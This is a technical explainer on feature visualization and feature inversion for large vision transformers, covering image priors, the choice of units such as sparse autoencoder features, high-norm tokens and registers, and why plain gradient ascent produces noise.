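# Feature visualization and feature inversion for large vision transformers without strong image priors

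## What the two methods compute and why they need an image prior

Feature visualization and feature inversion both produce images that help researchers study what a trained vision network responds to. In feature visualization, a researcher picks one part of the network, such as the output for "white shark" or a single neuron halfway through, and uses an optimizer to alter an image until that part responds strongly. Feature inversion starts from an existing photograph. The researcher records the network's internal response to it at some layer, then searches for a second image that produces the same response. The layer has mostly discarded whatever differs between the two images.

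Both methods worked on the convolutional networks of the 2010s, but they often produce noise on large vision transformers. A generative image model can clean up the pictures, but then it is hard to tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator.

### A vision transformer, from pixels to scores

A vision network passes an array of pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the numbers that an image produces at a layer are its activations. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Every step is differentiable in practice, so one can calculate how much a small change in each pixel would raise or lower any chosen activation. Both methods depend on this calculation.

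In a convolutional neural network (CNN), each convolutional layer slides small filters across its input. An early neuron depends on a small window of pixels, and the same filters apply to every window. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which drops most of this structure. A ViT cuts the image into square patches and flattens each one into a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels on a side, with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 768 numbers each. A learned matrix maps each patch to a vector, called its token. The network adds a learned position vector to each token, because the token doesn't otherwise record where the patch came from. It also puts an extra token, the CLS token, at the front. This token doesn't correspond to any patch, and its final state serves as the summary of the whole image.

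The 197 tokens then go through a stack of blocks with the same structure. If z is the table of all tokens, a block computes:

> z′ = z + Attention(Norm(z))
>
> z″ = z′ + FeedForward(Norm(z′))

Norm rescales each token. Attention passes information between tokens. The network computes a query, a key and a value from every token, compares each query with all the keys to get weights, and uses those weights to average the values. Several of these "heads" run in parallel. The feed-forward step processes each token separately, expanding it to four times its width, applying the GELU nonlinearity and shrinking the result back. Both steps add their result to the token instead of replacing it. After the last block, a final layer turns the CLS token into class scores.

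The smallest of the original models, ViT-Base, has 12 blocks, tokens of 768 numbers and 86 million parameters. ViT-Large has 24 blocks and 307 million parameters, and ViT-Huge has 32 blocks and 632 million parameters.

For visualization, the important difference from a CNN is that a vision transformer's architecture fixes little about the layout of an image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues build in two-dimensional structure at only two points, when they cut the image into patches and when they interpolate the position vectors to fit a larger image. The network has to learn all other spatial relations. *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi et al., 2022) points out that attention also spans the entire image from the start, so even a neuron in the first block can depend on every pixel. A pattern that excites a unit may therefore be scattered over the whole image, although the paper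 also finds that patch tokens in trained models stay surprisingly local until the last block.

### Activation maximization

A unit, in what follows, is whatever the researcher has chosen to visualize: a neuron, a channel, an output score or a direction in activation space. Let s(x) be the unit's response to an image x. Activation maximization, the usual way of doing feature visualization, solves

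> maximize over x:  s(x) − λR(x)

where R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less plausible by some standard, and λ is its weight. The network's parameters stay fixed and only the pixels change. The optimizer starts from noise or a blank image, runs the network forward, computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels, moves the pixels a small step along it and repeats this a few hundred or a few thousand times.

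Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the squared norm of the image as R. They started from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result. They used the raw class score as s, rather than the class probability, because the probability of "dog" can also rise when the scores of other classes, such as "cat", fall, and an image that lowers those scores need not look like a dog.

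The obvious alternative to synthesizing an image is to search a dataset for the photographs that activate the unit most, called its top examples. These are easy to interpret but don't show which part of the photograph the unit responds to. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, give the example of a lawn mower on grass. A unit could respond strongly to that photograph even if it ignores the grass. If an image made from scratch to activate the "lawn mower" unit also contains grass, that is stronger evidence that the grass contributes to the response.

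Some limit on x is necessary even for the simplest unit, a weighted sum of pixels s(x) = w·x. Doubling x doubles the response, so no best image exists. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), which named activation maximization, fixes the norm of x. The best image is then proportional to w, the unit's filter. Subtracting a penalty λ‖x‖² from the response instead gives x = w/(2λ), the same pattern with a contrast that depends on λ. In a deep network, the choice of penalty also affects the pattern itself.

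### Feature inversion

Let Φ(x) be the activations of image x at a chosen layer and x₀ the reference photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, posed the problem as

> minimize over x:  ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x)

and solved it by gradient descent from random noise. They divided the first term by ‖Φ(x₀)‖², which puts it on a comparable scale for every layer. The optimizer has no access to x₀ itself, only to its activations. Anything of the photograph that reappears in the result must have passed through the layer, or else R supplied it.

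Their R had two parts. One, the sixth power of the pixel values summed over the image, keeps pixels within a normal range. The other is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

> R(x) = Σ [ (difference to the right-hand neighbour)² + (difference to the neighbour below)² ]^(β/2)

The reconstructions had artefacts that did not come from the photograph. They developed isolated spikes with β = 1, and setting β = 2 removed the spikes but washed out the edges.

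### Many images, one response

Neither problem has a single answer. The 224-pixel colour image from above has 150,528 pixel values, and activation maximization only requires one number to be large. Inversion constrains the image more, by an amount that depends on the layer. The CLS token of ViT-Base holds 768 numbers, so an enormous family of images can match it. A full set of patch tokens holds 196 × 768 = 150,528 numbers, as many as the image has pixel values, so counting equations and unknowns no longer proves that other solutions exist. Even so, an optimizer stops at an approximate match, so the image can still vary in any way that barely changes the layer's output.

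Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed one photograph five times from a CNN's 1,000 class scores. The five images look different, but the network gives them practically the same scores.

Without a penalty, the typical member of such a family looks nothing like the photograph. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) started from white noise and matched the activations of real images at successive stages of ten vision networks. People then sorted the resulting images into 16 categories. They did well on images from early stages but fell to near chance on those from the latest stages in all ten networks. Many of these late-stage images looked like noise, although the networks classified them as they did the originals. Poor optimization does not explain this, because the activations generally matched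 well, often with correlations close to 1, and the small differences in match quality did not predict which images people could recognize.

This is expected given the size of the search space. Nearly all arrays of pixel values look like static to a person, and training on photographs does little to constrain how a network responds to static.

### The penalty as a prior

A selection rule therefore has to come from somewhere, and R is that rule. It is equivalent to an assumption about which images are plausible before anyone consults the network:

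> s(x) − λR(x) = log [ exp(s(x)) · exp(−λR(x)) ]
>
> = s(x) + log p(x) + constant,  where p(x) is proportional to exp(−λR(x))

Pixel values are bounded, so one can scale exp(−λR(x)) to sum to one over all images. The scaled function is a probability distribution p(x), an image prior. Maximizing the objective means finding the image with the highest product of prior and network response. Inversion has the same form, with minus the squared distance in place of s(x).

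Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) worked this out for class outputs in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*. For a class y, the product is p(x) · p(y|x), the prior times the classifier's probability for that class, so s(x) should strictly be the logarithm of that probability, not the raw score. For a hidden neuron, exp(s(x)) is not a probability, but the product still defines a distribution, which is the prior reweighted towards images that activate the neuron.

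In these terms, even setting λ = 0 assumes something about images, since it treats every array of pixels as equally plausible. The squared norm corresponds to a Gaussian distribution around the average image, with independent pixels. Random draws from that distribution look like static, and its most probable image is blank. Total variation is also lowest for a blank image. These penalties therefore discourage some properties that photographs rarely have, but capture very little of what photographs contain.

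Gradient ascent also finds only a peak of the product. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) list this "mode-seeking" as one of the biases of activation maximization, since the highest point of a distribution over images can be quite unlike a typical sample from it. They instead sample from the reweighted distribution, using a diffusion model as the prior.

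### From no prior to a trained generator

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) arranges earlier methods along a "spectrum of regularization". The methods are ordered by how much information about real photographs the prior contains, and with some additions the same order works for later methods.

- No prior. The optimizer may use any pixel array, and the result is mostly high-frequency noise. Olah and colleagues note that some of what the neuron genuinely detects tends to show up if one optimizes for long enough, but that the noise dominates.
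- Smoothness. Total variation and a slight blur after every step belong here. Both suppress noise, and both suppress real edges along with it.
- Frequency constraints. A Fourier transform rewrites the image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine grain, and the optimizer adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. The method can slow down the fine ones or, as in the magnitude-constrained optimization of Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, fix the strength of each at its average over real images.
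- Statistics of real images. The prior compares the result with measurements taken from a dataset. An early version penalized the distance between each patch of the synthetic image and the most similar patch in a database of training photographs.
- A trained generator. A second network G turns a short code into an image, and the optimizer searches over codes, so that only images that G can draw are possible at all.

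Top examples lie beyond the last item. They amount to a prior that allows only photographs which already exist.

The first four priors are weak, or at least much weaker than the fifth, a strong parametric prior whose assumptions are stored in the trained weights of another model. The order is not strict, because a heavily weighted smoothness penalty can shape an image more than a lightly weighted patch database. Random shifts, rotations and rescalings of the image during optimization are also hard to rank. They have no formula R(x), but they act as a prior because an object usually keeps its effect on a unit when it moves by a few pixels, while fine-grained noise rarely does.

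### Faithfulness and naturalness

There is a trade-off between the faithfulness and the naturalness of these pictures. Faithfulness is how well a picture shows what the network responds to, while naturalness is how much it resembles a photograph, regardless of what the network responds to.

In Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiments, stronger smoothing made the images look more natural but match the target activations less closely. For the last layer of their CNN, the average mismatch was 5.3 percent of the typical distance between two images' activations at the weakest of three smoothness settings, and 8.5 percent at the strongest, which had a hundred times the weight. They used the strongest setting for this layer because the images had to be visually meaningful. With much less smoothing, the match stayed very accurate but the images had "barely any resemblance to a natural image".

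In activation maximization, also, a higher score does not guarantee a more realistic image. When Fel and colleagues removed random cropping and noise from their procedure on a vision transformer, the class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images moved further from real photographs of the class. Nguyen and colleagues, who used a generator as the prior, found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognizable it was, and they tuned their settings for image quality.

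Both weak and strong priors can mislead. A network in use receives photographs, so a patch of static with an enormous score only shows how the function behaves on inputs it won't receive in practice. Olah and colleagues accordingly describe weakly regularized images as less connected to real use, but they also warn that strong regularization brings back misleading correlations. In the lawn mower example, grass in a synthetic image is evidence about the unit only if maximizing the unit's activation produced it, and a generator trained on photographs may well add grass under a lawn mower regardless of the unit. Fel and colleagues concede that their own weaker prior has a related problem, because an image that reveals a spurious cue the network relies on may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images.

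### The work up to 2017

Erhan and colleagues had little trouble with this in 2009. They used two early kinds of deep network, deep belief networks and stacked denoising autoencoders, with 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural scenes. For each unit, they ran the optimizer from nine random starting points, and to their surprise, most runs ended at roughly the same pattern.

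In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a CNN trained on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Their pictures show recognizable parts of objects, often with several aspects of a class mixed into one image. Inversion with total variation followed in 2014. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) then replaced the search with a second network trained to map activations directly to images. This network recovered colours and rough contours even from the predicted class probabilities. But it also learned what photographs tend to look like, so its reconstructions contain a learned prior.

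Nguyen and colleagues used such a decoder as the generator in activation maximization. The images for CaffeNet, the CNN whose activations the decoder had learned to invert, looked almost real. Quality dropped for two other CNNs, GoogLeNet and ResNet. Images of the same class also tended to share a composition, which Nguyen and colleagues addressed later in 2016 by adding a second learned prior, on the codes.

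Olah and colleagues returned to weak priors in 2017. They optimized an image's Fourier coefficients, scaled to equal energy, while applying small random shifts, rotations and changes of size to the image. This produced readable pictures for GoogLeNet's channels without a generator.

Apart from the 2009 experiments, all of these results came from convolutional networks. Ghiasi and colleagues wrote in 2022 that such methods had been less successful on vision transformers. A year later, Fel and colleagues reported that the weak-prior methods also failed on ResNet50V2, which is a convolutional network, so the transformer architecture cannot be the whole explanation.

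## Choosing what to visualize in a vision transformer

Early attempts to visualize features in vision transformers had trouble partly because of the choice of unit. With the same optimizer and the same weak prior, some units give readable images and others give noise. One has to choose a layer and a direction in its activations. Since the network computes the same quantities for every token, one also has to choose which tokens to include in the objective.

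### Output scores

The class score is the simplest target because it is a single number with a label, so anyone can judge whether a picture made for "white shark" contains something like a shark. But the whole network lies between the pixels and the score, so the picture reveals little about any particular layer. Many large vision transformers also don't have class scores. CLIP, for example, learns to match images with captions, and DINOv2 learns from unlabelled images.

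Adding such a score as a hint when the real target is an internal unit can ruin the visualization. Zhou and colleagues did this deliberately, keeping an internal feature's activation between about 16 and 18 while also rewarding agreement with a caption that described a great white shark. As the agreement score rose from about 4 to 41, the content of the images changed drastically, although the feature stayed roughly as active.

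### Attention vectors and feed-forward neurons

The historical starting point for internal units is the 2022 study by Ghiasi and colleagues, who visualized 38 models. Most of their examples come from ViT-B/16, the Base model with 16-pixel patches. A channel collects the same entry of the token vector from every patch. Their objective is the sum of one channel over all patches:

> maximize over x:  Σₚ f(x)ₚ,  where f(x)ₚ is the channel's activation at patch p

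The method also used a total variation penalty and random changes to the image. Its 400 steps took at most 90 seconds per picture.

Visualizing keys, queries and values produced high-frequency patterns that looked much the same in early and deep layers. The inputs to the attention layers worked somewhat better, giving roughly meaningful pictures in early blocks but failing in later ones. Only the activations in the middle of the feed-forward step, after the GELU, gave consistently readable pictures. At that point, the network has expanded each token from 768 numbers to 3,072.

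One neuron in the fifth layer produced an image that looked like gravel. The dataset image that activated it most showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the neuron was active on almost all the rocky patches but not on the lizard. Some neurons in CLIP were more abstract. The synthesized image for one showed skulls and tombstones, but its top dataset examples also included zombies and bloody weapons. Another produced a crowd of people, but its top examples suggested that it responds to many copies of any object. A single synthesized image can therefore be accurate but make a neuron seem more specific than it is.

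Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the failures to the number of concepts the network has to represent. In their view, there are far more than 768, so each entry of a 768-number vector has to represent several, while a vector with 3,072 entries has more room to keep them separate. This fits the better results in early blocks, where there are presumably fewer concepts to represent.

This is a hypothesis, though, and the activations being compared differ in more than width. The GELU acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a distinct role. Keys and queries affect the output only through their dot products. Rotating all the keys and queries of an attention head in the same way changes their entries but not their dot products, so the network's output stays the same. So there is no particular reason to expect a single entry of a key to mean anything, however wide the key is.

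The 38 models are also not that large. The plain ViTs are Base size or smaller, and only the Swin and Twins families, which modify the architecture, include large versions.

### Which layer, and which token

Ghiasi and colleagues used a masking test to confirm that patch tokens stay local until the last block. In the top examples of each channel, they blacked out the patches where the channel was inactive, then a growing share of the active patches. In every block except the last, the number of patches that stayed active fell in proportion to the share blacked out, so the activations mostly depended on what was in the patch itself.

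Two further tests examined the last block of ViT-B/16, which normally classifies 84.20% of ImageNet images correctly with its first guess. In one, the patches could not attend to the CLS token until the twelfth block, which it entered with a fixed value that contained no information about the image. Accuracy was still 78.61%. The other test applied the final classifier to a single patch token instead of the CLS token, without retraining. Accuracy averaged 75.75% over the patches and was 80.16% for the best one.

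In this model, the last block gives the CLS token most of what the classifier needs and spreads much the same information over all the patches. The CLS token is therefore a sensible target at the very end but a doubtful one earlier. The tests show that the classifier can mostly do without whatever the token holds before the last block, not that the token is empty. Patch tokens are good targets for local patterns up to the second-to-last block, but in the last block a channel tends to be active across the whole image, as with a shopping-cart feature whose activation was almost uniform.

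It is less clear how far this carries over to other models. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on single output tokens of DINOv2-Large. The classifier trained on the CLS token reached 85.6% accuracy on ImageNet, while the one trained on the token of a central patch reached only 73.3%. The choice of token matters more in a model like this.

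### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Feed-forward neurons are more readable than keys, but many still respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. As Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe it, a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting these directions overlap a little. The activation vector e of a token is then approximately

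> e ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j, zⱼ is how strongly the feature is present, and m is much larger than the length of e. With so many directions, they can't all be at right angles. But if only a few of the zⱼ differ from zero at any one time, the overlaps rarely cause confusion.

The value of neuron i is the i-th entry of this sum. Every feature whose direction has a large i-th entry can raise that value, so an optimizer that maximizes the neuron can use any of these features or a blend of them. The resulting image may mix features that the network represents separately.

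A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses a common version:

> z = TopK(W_enc(e − b))
>
> ê = W_dec z + b

The encoder turns e into a much longer list of numbers, TopK keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero, and the decoder reconstructs the vector as ê from those k numbers. Training minimizes the difference between ê and e. For example, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained an SAE with 24,576 features for a CLIP model whose tokens have 768 numbers.

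To visualize feature j, one runs the image through the network and then the encoder, and optimizes the image to maximize zⱼ. The encoder is linear up to the TopK step, so this amounts to picking another direction in the same layer. It puts no constraint on the image and needs the same kind of prior as before. A feature outside the top K has zero value and zero gradient, so the optimizer can't make progress from an image in which the feature is inactive. Maximizing the feature's value before the TopK step avoids this.

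### Are SAE features better targets?

In a pilot by Zhou and colleagues, images generated for SAE features shared a concept more clearly than images generated for neurons. They drew 100 neurons and 100 SAE features at random from a convolutional version of DINOv3 and made four images for each with a diffusion sampler. GPT-5.4 then rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the four images shared a concept. The mean rating was 2.90 for SAE features and 2.24 for neurons. With a pass mark of 2.5, 74% of the SAE features and 28% of the neurons passed.

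That is a big gap, but the pilot measures whether four pictures agree with each other. A neuron that responds to several things should fail even if every picture of it is faithful. The result is decent evidence that neurons are mixed, and weaker evidence that the pictures of SAE features are faithful. It also comes from one judge and a network that isn't a transformer. Whether a unit passes depends on the judge. When four people used the same scale to rate pictures of 100 SAE features, their averages ranged from 2.31 to 3.57.

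The human ratings in the residual replacement study do cover transformers. For each layer, the researchers rated 640 units, a random mix of neurons and SAE features, as interpretable ("yes", "maybe" or "no") without knowing which were which. Sixteen students with no background in the field rated units in the same way. Both groups found SAE features clearly more interpretable than neurons in every layer. Ratings were lowest in the middle layers, where the researchers found features for concepts such as the gap between two objects or a vanishing point. The raters saw top examples rather than synthesized images, so the results are evidence about the units, not the visualization method.

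Chiaburu and colleagues are more sceptical. They used an automated test that works as follows:

1. A captioning model describes each cell of a 4-by-4 grid over the image.
2. A language model reads the captions for five top examples, along with the feature's activations, and guesses the concept.
3. The language model uses this guess to predict the activations on ten other images, five top examples and five random ones.
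4. The correlation between predicted and real activations is the feature's score.

Across 27 combinations of SAE type, network and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although the SAEs reconstructed the activations well in every case. The score did not correlate strongly with other common measures of SAE interpretability.

The low scores may have other causes. Captions lose visual detail, a limitation acknowledged in the paper, and the check against human judgment covered only two features and 14 usable images. Two of the three SAE types were also hardly sparse. Their densities, as measured in the paper, were about 0.5 and 0.2, compared with 0.008 for the third type, which scored between 0.275 and 0.433. If superposition is the reason for using an SAE, the sparse SAEs are the relevant test. On present evidence, SAE features are a better default than neurons, but reconstruction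 quality alone is a poor guide to choosing an SAE.

### From a map of activations to one number

A neuron or SAE feature in the patch tokens has one value per patch. In ViT-B/16 this gives a map of 196 values, but gradient ascent needs a single number to maximize. That number can be the sum, the mean, the maximum, or a mixture of these. The sum and the mean have the same optimum unless the objective also includes a penalty.

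Suppose the optimizer could make either of two images. One contains a single object that activates the feature at 20 on four patches and leaves it at 0 elsewhere. The other is covered in a texture that activates the feature at 5 on every patch.

| Reduction | Single object | Repeated texture |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 80 | 980 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 5 |
| Maximum | 20 | 5 |
| 0.3 × maximum + 0.7 × mean | 6.3 | 5 |

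Maximizing the sum of a feature's activations over all patches favours repeated texture that fills the image, even when the texture is a much weaker match than a single instance would be. This is fine for a feature that detects gravel but misleading for one that detects dog noses. Maximizing the largest activation favours one strong instance. However, the gradient then passes only through the strongest patch, so the other patches matter only insofar as attention carries their information there, and the strongest patch may change from one optimization step to the next.

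Zhou and colleagues used the mixture in the last row, counting negative activations as zero in the mean. They found it more stable than the maximum alone and reported that it helped suppress repetitive texture. With 196 active patches, the strongest gets 85 times as much weight in the gradient as any other, but the others still get some. The mixture doesn't remove the bias entirely, since a texture that reached 7 instead of 5 in the example would win.

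The best choice depends on how a feature normally behaves, which can be seen in its top examples. The residual replacement study found that features in early layers often fire on only a few patches, or just one. One of them detects L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lies neatly inside a patch. An activation of 20 on a single patch gives a mean of 0.1 over the map, so averaging would almost erase such a feature. Other features respond to a fixed row, column or patch regardless of its content, so no synthesized content can illustrate them.

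Han, Kim and Kwak traced activations in CLIP back to the input and found that the patch where a feature fires is often not the patch that makes it fire (*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, 2025). A feature that seemed to detect open mouths also needed eyes and a nose. The optimization should therefore cover the whole image, even when the objective uses the feature's activation at only one patch.

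The target activation level also affects what a visualization shows. Zhou and colleagues sampled images for one feature at increasing levels of activation. The images at low levels mostly show green surfaces and line markings, as on a tennis court, while a tennis ball dominates those at high levels.

### High-norm tokens and registers

In many vision transformers, a small share of the patch tokens develop much larger norms than the rest, usually in uniform parts of the background. These outliers can distort any of these reductions. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an open version of CLIP, Jiang and colleagues traced the outliers to fewer than ten feed-forward neurons. These neurons fire at every outlier position, and copying their activations to another patch moved the outlier there.

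The neurons associated with outlier tokens are post-nonlinearity neurons, the kind from which Ghiasi and colleagues got readable pictures, but they don't seem to detect any object. A picture of one would presumably show whatever makes a patch likely to become an outlier, which may be little more than a blank area. Comparing a neuron's activation map with a map of token norms should identify most of these neurons before they are visualized.

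The outlier tokens hold information about the whole image. In the DINOv2-Large test, a classifier given an outlier token reached 84.5% accuracy, close to the accuracy from the CLS token and far above that from the central patch. If the maximum over patches comes from an outlier token, it does not measure a local pattern.

SAE features have the same problem. The encoder is linear, so a token with a very large norm can produce very large activations. Ro and colleagues gave CLIP two crops of the same image, shifted by one patch, and compared where each feature fired in the area the crops shared. Most features stayed in place, but in CLIP-L/14, 4,881 of 32,768 moved a lot. The features that moved had an average activation of 172 on outlier tokens and 2.7 on ordinary ones. In the examples the researchers inspected, the top images for these features were often less coherent, though some shared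 a theme. Features that fail this test are poor candidates for visualization, at least when the objective uses the maximum activation.

One remedy is to exclude outlier tokens from the reduction, but there is no agreed definition of an outlier. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses the tokens with the top 2% of norms in each model, but this labels some tokens as outliers even in a model with no real ones. Jiang and colleagues used a fixed threshold, which has to be reset for each model.

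The cleaner solution is to pick a model with registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch and give the network somewhere else to put the large values. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) reports that with four registers, DINOv2's patch tokens no longer contain outliers. Jiang and colleagues get a similar effect without retraining by adding an empty token and moving the responsible neurons' activations to it. DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3% after this change. All of this work used real images, so the benefit for synthesized ones is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

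Register tokens could also be visualization targets, and they would need no reduction over patches. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, trained separate SAEs on register tokens and high-norm outlier patch tokens in layer 8 of small DINOv2 models. Register features mostly matched high-level concepts, while outlier features matched background and texture. Removing the five most active register features made the network's representations 48% less similar to the originals, compared with 0.3% for the outlier features.

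The second result is hard to interpret, because removing the five least active register features had nearly the same effect (47%). The labels are also open to doubt, because they came from captions of the patches where a feature fired. Outliers tend to be in the background, so the captions would mention background regardless of what the token held. A cross-check with CLIP matched the labels, but Jiang and colleagues got high accuracy from outlier tokens, which suggests that these tokens hold much more than texture.

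## Why gradient ascent gives noise on large models

Even a well-chosen unit can give an unreadable picture if the optimizer is free to change every pixel. The result is usually a fine-grained pattern that activates the unit strongly but looks like static to a person. This also happens with convolutional networks, but the remedies developed for them work less well on large modern models.

### Plain ascent on pixels

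Each step of plain gradient ascent changes the image x by

> x ← x + η · ∂s/∂x

where s is the unit's response and η is the step size. The gradient ∂s/∂x has one entry per pixel value, which is positive if raising that value would raise the response and negative if lowering it would. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, point out that this gradient often has large high-frequency components. In other words, its entries change abruptly from one pixel to the next.

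Suppose a 224×224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, and every entry of the gradient has size 0.01 and a random sign. Moving each value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry raises the response by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9. Brightening the whole image by the same amount changes the response by only about 0.015, because the positive and negative entries mostly cancel. Static too faint to notice therefore has nearly 400 times the effect of a smooth change. Real gradients aren't random, but as long as they are jagged, jagged changes raise the response most.

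Nobody fully understands where the jaggedness comes from. *Feature Visualization* attributes part of it to pooling and to strided convolutions, which apply a filter only at every nth position. Some pixels then feed into more outputs than their neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. A ViT has no pooling or overlapping filters, but it cuts the image into 16-pixel patches, which amounts to a convolution with a stride of 16, and the gradient can jump at each patch border. Zhu and Cangelosi found a grid pattern in the changes they optimized for a ViT, but little or none in those for ResNet50V2, and they suggest the patches as a possible cause.

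### The link to adversarial examples

Gradient ascent can also produce adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's prediction. Zhu and Cangelosi started from a photograph of a ladybug and raised the "monarch butterfly" score for 30 steps, limiting each pixel's change to 1% of the pixel range for ResNet50V2 and 5% for ViT-B/16. Both networks then misclassified the image. The objective included a total variation penalty on the change, so a smoothness penalty alone doesn't rule out such images.

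Large pretrained models are easy to fool in this way. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann et al., 2025) measured how often models match human judgments of which of two images is more similar to a reference image. CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder matched them 85.1% of the time. After the researchers changed the reference image by at most 4/255 per pixel value, it matched them 0.0% of the time.

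The static does produce a high response, so the optimization has not failed. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) points out that both readable pictures and noise can match a given CLIP embedding (the vector that CLIP computes for a whole image or caption), and that unguided ascent typically produces noise. The standard remedies penalize the noise, keep it from raising the response, or slow its growth.

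### Smoothness penalties and blurring

Total variation and blurring are based on the assumption that neighbouring pixels should be similar, which is true of most pixels in a photograph but false at an edge. With the squared version of total variation, a jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring pixels gives a penalty of 1² = 1. Spreading the same jump over ten equal steps reduces the penalty to 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so the squared version favours blurred edges. The unsquared version gives a penalty of 1 in both cases and so does not favour blurring, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found that it allows isolated spikes.

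Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. According to *Feature Visualization*, it is equivalent to a squared penalty on each wave in the image, with larger penalties at higher frequencies. Edges are also made of high-frequency waves, so they fade along with the noise. A bilateral filter preserves edges somewhat better because it averages only pixels of similar brightness.

The weight of the penalty is also hard to set. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-In Inversion*, varied it for a ResNet-50 and got noisy images at low weights and blurry ones at high weights. They also report that the best weights differ widely between architectures and training sets. *SALVE* (2025) still uses such penalties, combining total variation and a squared-norm penalty with random transformations to visualize sparse autoencoder features.

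### Random changes to the image

Another approach is to alter the image at random before each step, so that the optimization reinforces only patterns that still raise the objective after the change. In each of 2,560 steps, *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

If a unit is just a weighted sum of pixels, averaging over random shifts is equivalent to blurring its filter, which removes fine detail. A unit in a deep network may respond to an eye wherever it appears, so the eye can keep its sharp outline. The method therefore relies on the unit's response staying about the same when the image shifts, and it hides any detail for which this isn't true.

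| Random change | Assumption about the unit | What the picture can no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | Exact position doesn't matter | Preferences for a fixed place, or for a corner lying neatly inside one patch |
| Rotation and rescaling | Small changes of angle and size don't matter | Narrow tuning to one orientation or to one grain of texture |
| Colour shift | Overall colour and contrast don't matter | Which colours the unit prefers |
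| Added noise | The pattern is strong enough to stand out | Faint textures that the unit really detects |

These random changes also lower the response. Fel and colleagues found a trade-off between score and realism in both Fourier-based images and their own method. Removing the random changes raised the average class score from 3.22 to 12.4.

At each step, most recent methods alter many copies of the image, often 32, and average the gradients. This gives a steadier direction than a single random copy. But the optimization then maximizes the average response to the altered copies, not the network's response to a single unaltered image. Croce and colleagues left this multi-view averaging out of their main experiments because they wanted to study CLIP's similarity measure as people actually use it.

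### Optimizing frequencies instead of pixels

The Fourier parameterization leaves the objective alone and changes the route that the optimizer takes. It writes the image as

> x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. The optimizer adjusts z, a list with one coefficient per wave. The weights w are fixed, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A common choice is to make each weight proportional to 1/f, where f is the wave's frequency, because the waves in photographs weaken at about that rate.

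Plain gradient ascent applies the weight wₖ twice. Changing coefficient zₖ changes the image only wₖ times as much, so the gradient for zₖ contains a factor of wₖ, and the resulting step is multiplied by wₖ again when it is applied to the image. A wave with ten times the frequency therefore grows 100 times more slowly when the image gradient is equally strong at both frequencies. Adam, the optimizer used in *Feature Visualization*, divides each step by the typical size of that coefficient's gradient. This cancels one factor of wₖ, so the wave grows only about ten times more slowly.

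Rescaling the coordinates like this is called preconditioning. It excludes no image and doesn't change which image scores highest, but it can change which local maximum the optimizer reaches. High frequencies can still build up if the gradient keeps pointing toward them. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the method only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior. Longer runs kept improving the objective, which suggests that it only speeds up the search, but it also reduced high-frequency patterns with all other remedies switched off, which suggests that it acts as a prior. With a limited number of steps, the distinction hardly matters, because the optimizer won't reach images that take too many steps.

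The frequency weights are essential because, apart from an overall scale, an unweighted Fourier transform only rotates the coordinate system, and plain gradient ascent follows the same path in rotated coordinates. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the Fourier domain with suppressing noise, but their printed algorithm has no weights, so any improvement would have to come from elsewhere in their procedure, such as its random shifts, rotations and changes of scale. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualizes features of diffusion models, applies the weights directly to the gradient. It scales the gradient's spectrum by the inverse of the frequency at every step, and it also adds a total variation penalty.

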